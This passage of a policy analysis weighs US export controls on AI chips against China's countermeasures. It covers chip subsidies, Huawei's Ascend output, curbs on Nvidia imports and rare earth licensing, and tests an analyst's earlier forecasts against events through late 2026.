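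DeepSeek's chips were not very far behind the leading ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* notes that they included H800s, which China could import until October 2023. The company's success is therefore better evidence that the 2022 rule was too loose than that the later rules don't work. Some observers suspected that DeepSeek had a hidden supply of better chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek*.

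The more important reply is that a company needs chips to run experiments and serve users as well as for the training run that makes the news, and that competitors with more chips can also benefit from a more efficient method. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips against 6.89 million.

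Rhodium's scenarios for the next few years start from a much smaller gap of about six to one between the stock of computing power in the United States and everything Chinese firms can use, including foreign chips. Much of China's capacity must therefore come from chips it did not make, which is why sales, smuggling and rental matter.

In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip, and Chinese state media celebrated the defeat of American sanctions. Lu said it was too early to tell whether the sanctions had failed, because Huawei had sold only about a million of the phones and nobody knew whether it could make the chips in quantity. By the same reasoning, one AI model can't settle whether US controls have failed.

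Her sentence about DeepSeek still holds as worded. Chinese companies have since built models that Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* calls world-class, so the controls have not kept China from making good models. But the controls seem to limit how much Chinese companies can do with AI, as Tencent's and Alibaba's warnings of delays in November 2026 suggest. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports the controls but accepts that they can at best slow China down.

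### The case for strict controls

In 2023, Lu doubted that a lead in the newest chips had much military value. She said that fighter jets and guided missiles mostly run on chips that are many generations old, which is partly why Russia and Iran can still get parts for their weapons. She admitted that nobody outside the government knows which chips the best American weapons use. Her argument is a good objection to controls meant to keep advanced chips out of missiles. It is weaker against the Commerce Department's stated aim in December 2024 of limiting China's military use of AI, because military AI may depend on data centres full of new chips.

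The strongest argument for strict controls is that if models can soon develop their successors without human help, a country with more computing power could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Rhodium explains that Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls therefore think the United States has only a short time to use its advantage. They also see a link with safety, because if such AI is dangerous enough that American companies ought to slow down, those companies can do so without risking their lead only if China slows down too.

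Opponents of tighter controls, such as Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, see self-improving AI as another step in normal progress. They argue that such controls push China to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. The figures in Rhodium's scenarios show how many times larger American computing capacity would be than the capacity available to Chinese firms.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
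|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent computing power through large US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement, with no H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in every column of the table. The opponents' argument holds only if the controls themselves cause Chinese production to grow faster. Even then, the American lead would be larger in 2027 under strict enforcement and fivefold in 2030 under either policy. The opponents could still be right about lost sales, which the table doesn't measure and which Lu has emphasised more than the size of the lead. Wessner (2026) takes a position between the two camps in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*. He thinks controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and he wants targeted restrictions and sustained investment in American innovation.

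Rhodium thinks smuggling and unregulated rental must end under either policy. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Ten days later senators questioned Huang about how many of Nvidia's chips had ended up in China. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* examined the questions Huang's answers had left open.

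## China's countermeasures and the prospects for agreement on AI

China has responded to the American controls by building up its own chip industry and restricting mineral exports to foreign manufacturers. Lu spoke about self-reliance at some length in 2021 and 2023, but her only known public comment on the mineral controls is one sentence long.

### Why Lu doubted self-reliance

China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 made "science and technology self-reliance" a major theme. Lu told the Technology Policy Institute in October 2021 that this sounded "very sexy, very patriotic or nationalistic", but that "self-reliance" was "somewhat of an exaggerated word". She thought the political push might reduce China's dependence on foreign suppliers a little. She didn't expect the United States to make everything at home either. She said American chip companies hoped $52 billion in subsidies would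 secure 20% to 30% of the world's manufacturing capacity.

Chinese officials had studied how South Korea and Taiwan built their chip industries, and Lu thought they probably realised that their own approach was inefficient and would take several rounds of trial and error. But the market might take 10 or 15 years to produce a Chinese chip industry, or might never produce one, and party leaders felt they could not wait because of the tension with Washington. By 2021 chips were the technology issue that "keeps President Xi awake at night", up from somewhere in the top five or ten priorities of earlier plans.

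If Lu was right that China subsidises chips because it fears losing its supply, rather than to make money, waste and disappointing returns alone would not stop the programme. Her comments in her 2023 interview fit this. China had pledged about $50 billion to the industry since 2014, and press estimates put the next round at around $40 billion. Officials had chosen projects partly by whom they knew and trusted, and a former industry minister who helped to distribute the money was under investigation for corruption. Economic growth was well below Eurasia Group's earlier forecasts. Even so, Beijing didn't seem to be slowing its spending on chips.

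In 2021 Lu singled out electronic design automation as the bottleneck. Engineers use this software to lay out and test a chip before it is made, and they can't design a modern processor by hand because it has billions of transistors. Washington used China's dependence on the software in May 2025 by restricting sales, then lifted the restriction in early July as part of a bargain over rare earths. In May 2026 Huawei's chip chief acknowledged that the company's latest approach to chip design still required new software tools, according to Counterpoint Research's *China's Huawei reveals chip design breakthrough amid US sanctions* (2026). The admission suggests that the bottleneck remained, although Huawei's approach is too unusual to show much about how well Chinese software handles ordinary designs.

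Lithography is at least as hard. In 2023 Lu said many analysts thought China would need ten years, in an optimistic scenario, to build an equivalent of ASML's most advanced machines, and might never do it entirely alone. More recently Tim Rühlig, an analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies, told DW that China may need "a decade or so" to catch up in advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated the necessary extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip.

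### The 2021 scenarios five years on

Lu outlined three scenarios for the subsidy race in October 2026. Countries might cut unprofitable subsidies, they might keep spending until they reached a financial limit, or a few that spent wisely might gain. The scenarios covered all the countries in the race, so China's record tests only part of the forecast.

China has not scaled back its support for chip companies. In October 2025 the city of Shenzhen alone launched a ten-year, 5 billion yuan fund for them, according to a timeline by the German research institute MERICS. China has not obviously reached a financial limit either, though the costs are becoming apparent. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported in October 2026 that Huawei had borrowed 15 billion yuan (about $2.3 billion) from six Chinese banks as its research and memory costs rose.

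That leaves the third scenario, in which China looks much more successful when measured by chips than by computing power. Huawei began mass production of its Ascend 950PR AI chip in March 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported orders for nearly 800,000 of them this year, in addition to a similar number of older chips. It also reported that DeepSeek had spent months rewriting its core code to work with Huawei's software instead of Nvidia's. But Feith estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, 800,000 Ascends would match the computing power of 100,000 to 160,000 Nvidia chips, while the United States is expected to produce the equivalent of nearly seven million this year.

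Forecasters disagree about the direction of the gap. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output of AI computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The research group Epoch AI starts from a lower figure but expects a slight recovery. It breaks the gap into two parts:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
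| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | nearly 3 times | 9 times |

Multiplying the two rows puts Huawei's output at roughly 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. The percentage rises because Chinese factories will make much more memory, but improvements in Nvidia's chips limit the gain. Smuggling wouldn't change the result much. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

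Lu also said in 2021 that growing another national champion might take five years or less. Huawei was already a champion, but its recovery is the closest comparison. Brookings' *Ball game's over* treats the company's 2023 phone as proof that it had recovered from the American ban and could compete fully with American products. At the time, Lu thought Huawei had pushed older machines to their limit, that patriotism explained part of the demand, and that the phone was not "a meaningful breakthrough from geopolitical perspective". Her main doubt was about quantity. Huawei will have settled that doubt if it fills its Ascend orders, although the factories it relies on are still stuck on the 5- to 7-nanometre generation of technology.

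### Beijing's pressure not to buy Nvidia

Beijing has also made sure that Chinese chips have customers. At first, officials made no formal announcement but urged private companies to use Huawei's chips, according to GZERO Media's *China wants its companies to ditch Nvidia*. By September 2025 the CAC had "once again" told companies not to buy from Nvidia, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. A directive then required all new state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, according to a Reuters report that November, summarised in *China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root*.

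China then put pressure on imports of the chips that Washington had just agreed to sell. Cao and Ji (2026) explain in *China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice* that a Chinese probe of the H20 had become a de facto import ban and that Beijing was also keeping out the H200. In May 2026 China banned imports of some Nvidia chips outright, according to Semafor's *China bans import of some Nvidia chips*. Jensen Huang said the same month that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). Four months later, Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not reaching China.

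Many Chinese companies would probably have bought American chips if Beijing had let them. The historian Chris Miller said in GBH's *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (2025) that private firms might like to, but that the government wanted them to build up the domestic industry and "doesn't trust U.S. supply chains". Because Beijing has kept out Huawei's main competitor, Huawei's gains in China are weak evidence that its chips are good enough. Chinese internet companies also kept renting Nvidia chips abroad, which Washington did not restrict until November 2026.

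Lu's doubts about the word "self-reliance" have held up, since China still depends on foreign computing power. She seems to have underestimated how much American business Beijing would turn away. In 2021 she stressed that companies in both countries depended on each other and wanted to keep doing business together. They did, but their governments have largely overruled them on AI chips.

On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi's state visit to the White House, CNBC published an article about China's AI chips with the words "You can't choke us off" in its headline as a message for Trump. Eurasia Group lists the article as analysis by Lu. The quoted words are unattributed in the headline and could be a journalist's summary of Beijing's position, so they are not evidence that Lu has changed her mind and now thinks the controls have failed.

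### From few options to rare earth licences

In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI. Two days later the Wall Street Journal published an article headlined "China's options for retaliation are few after US investment ban". Eurasia Group also lists this article among Lu's press pieces, but again the headline is the newspaper's. This view was common at the time, although at the start of that month China had begun to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

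China already had the means for larger countermeasures. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) divide the AI industry into layers, from raw materials to applications, and rate the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and China dominant in critical raw materials. Each side can therefore hurt the other, and China's minerals are hard to replace quickly. Swanson and Tobin note that the United States could need years to restart rare earth production.

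Beijing began by restricting its own exports. Since April 2025, companies in China have needed a licence to export seven rare earths and magnets made from them. The Chinese supplier applies for the licence, and the foreign customer has to disclose what it will use the material for.

On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry extended the system to goods made in other countries. It borrowed the logic of the American foreign direct product rule, and it would have worked as follows:

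1. A foreign company makes a listed product, such as a magnet. If Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1% of its value, or if the company used Chinese refining or magnet-making technology, the product is covered.
2. Before selling it to a customer in a third country, the company must get a licence from the ministry in Beijing.
3. The ministry looks at the buyer and the purpose. It will normally refuse military customers, and it decides case by case if the product will help to make advanced chips or AI with possible military uses.

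Suppose a Japanese company sells an American maker of chip equipment a $1,000 magnet containing $5 worth of Chinese dysprosium. Because the dysprosium makes up 0.5% of the magnet's value, the company needs Beijing's permission. If the equipment will make processors at 14 nanometres or below, Beijing reviews the application individually. Washington had set its own limit on Chinese chipmaking at 14 nanometres three years earlier.

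China can't inspect warehouses abroad, but a company that ignored the rule would risk its future supply of rare earths. American pressure on Huawei's suppliers worked similarly. The Chinese rule reached further, though, because the American one had concentrated on advanced chips. Miller told Swanson and Tobin that the Chinese rule could affect almost all semiconductors made anywhere.

Lu said in the same article that the extent to which China was willing to disrupt the global supply chain "scares the rest of the world." She didn't say how other countries would respond. Frightened governments might comply, as many did with the American rules, or they might pay for mines and refineries outside China, which would weaken Beijing's position over time. Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University, suggested that Beijing was already considering this second possibility. He said Chinese officials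 had noticed American efforts to revive rare earth mining and wanted to show their leverage before Trump and Xi met.

### What China suspended

Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November 2025, and his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said of the Chinese system, "Our expectation is that this never goes into effect." The part that covers foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025 but so far has not. Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of October, and China suspended the October rules for a year. In return, according to MERICS, Washington cut tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and delayed restrictions on the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

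The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but *Xi summit* (2026) reported that the two governments extended it in September to 10 January 2027. The extension should keep the October rules on hold until then. The suspension never covered the April 2025 licences, which still give Beijing control over the flow of rare earths. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reported that American officials complained in September that rare earth deliveries were falling short of what China had promised.

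A suspended rule can still influence policy. Bresnick (2026) argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that the rare earth controls "spooked" the Trump administration into a technology détente, at the risk of giving up a long-term advantage for short-term calm. The delay to the subsidiary rule supports this argument. The H200 decision is less clear evidence, because the administration also hoped to keep China dependent on American chips.

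China's leverage didn't stop Washington from issuing the remote-access rule in November 2026, less than two months before the truce was to end. Beijing promised "necessary measures" the next day, CNA reported in *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that Xi was to host Trump in Shenzhen within days and that the minerals deadline was approaching.

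China has also used minerals against a close American ally. On 25 June 2026 Bloomberg Television carried an item headlined "China halts key mineral exports to Japan amid dispute", which Eurasia Group also credits to Lu. The headline does not indicate her view of the dispute. The episode lends some support to her remarks eight months earlier about the rest of the world, since Japan was the target this time rather than a bystander.

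### Bargains on trade and talks on AI

Lu has been cautious about what Washington and Beijing can settle. In 2021 she said that China had considered concessions on data flows and cloud services when the first Trump administration's tariffs were hurting it, but that the pressure had since eased and only smaller steps, such as some tariff relief, were likely. In 2023 she hoped relations would become more stable after 2024, but said she would have little positive to say if Trump came back. His return brought a severe trade war, but also a truce and an exchange of state visits, a more positive outcome than her remark implied. The truce is closer to her 2021 forecast. It lowers tariffs, provides for soybean purchases and postpones restrictions, but leaves the main disputes over technology for later.

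Talks on AI itself have produced very little. China and the United States both signed the declaration of Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and their officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 without a joint result. The most concrete step came that November, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan. In September they agreed to keep talking, and Xi called for human control of AI, according to *Trump-Xi summit live* (2026). Greer still described setting up channels of communication on AI as one of the main challenges, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). The two sides disagree over chips, regulation and alleged copying of American technology, according to AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*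 (2026). China has also sought a wider forum. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, possibly based in Shanghai, and a year later Xi promised developing countries more support with AI, according to the Associated Press's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). Lu has made no known public statement on any of these talks or proposals.
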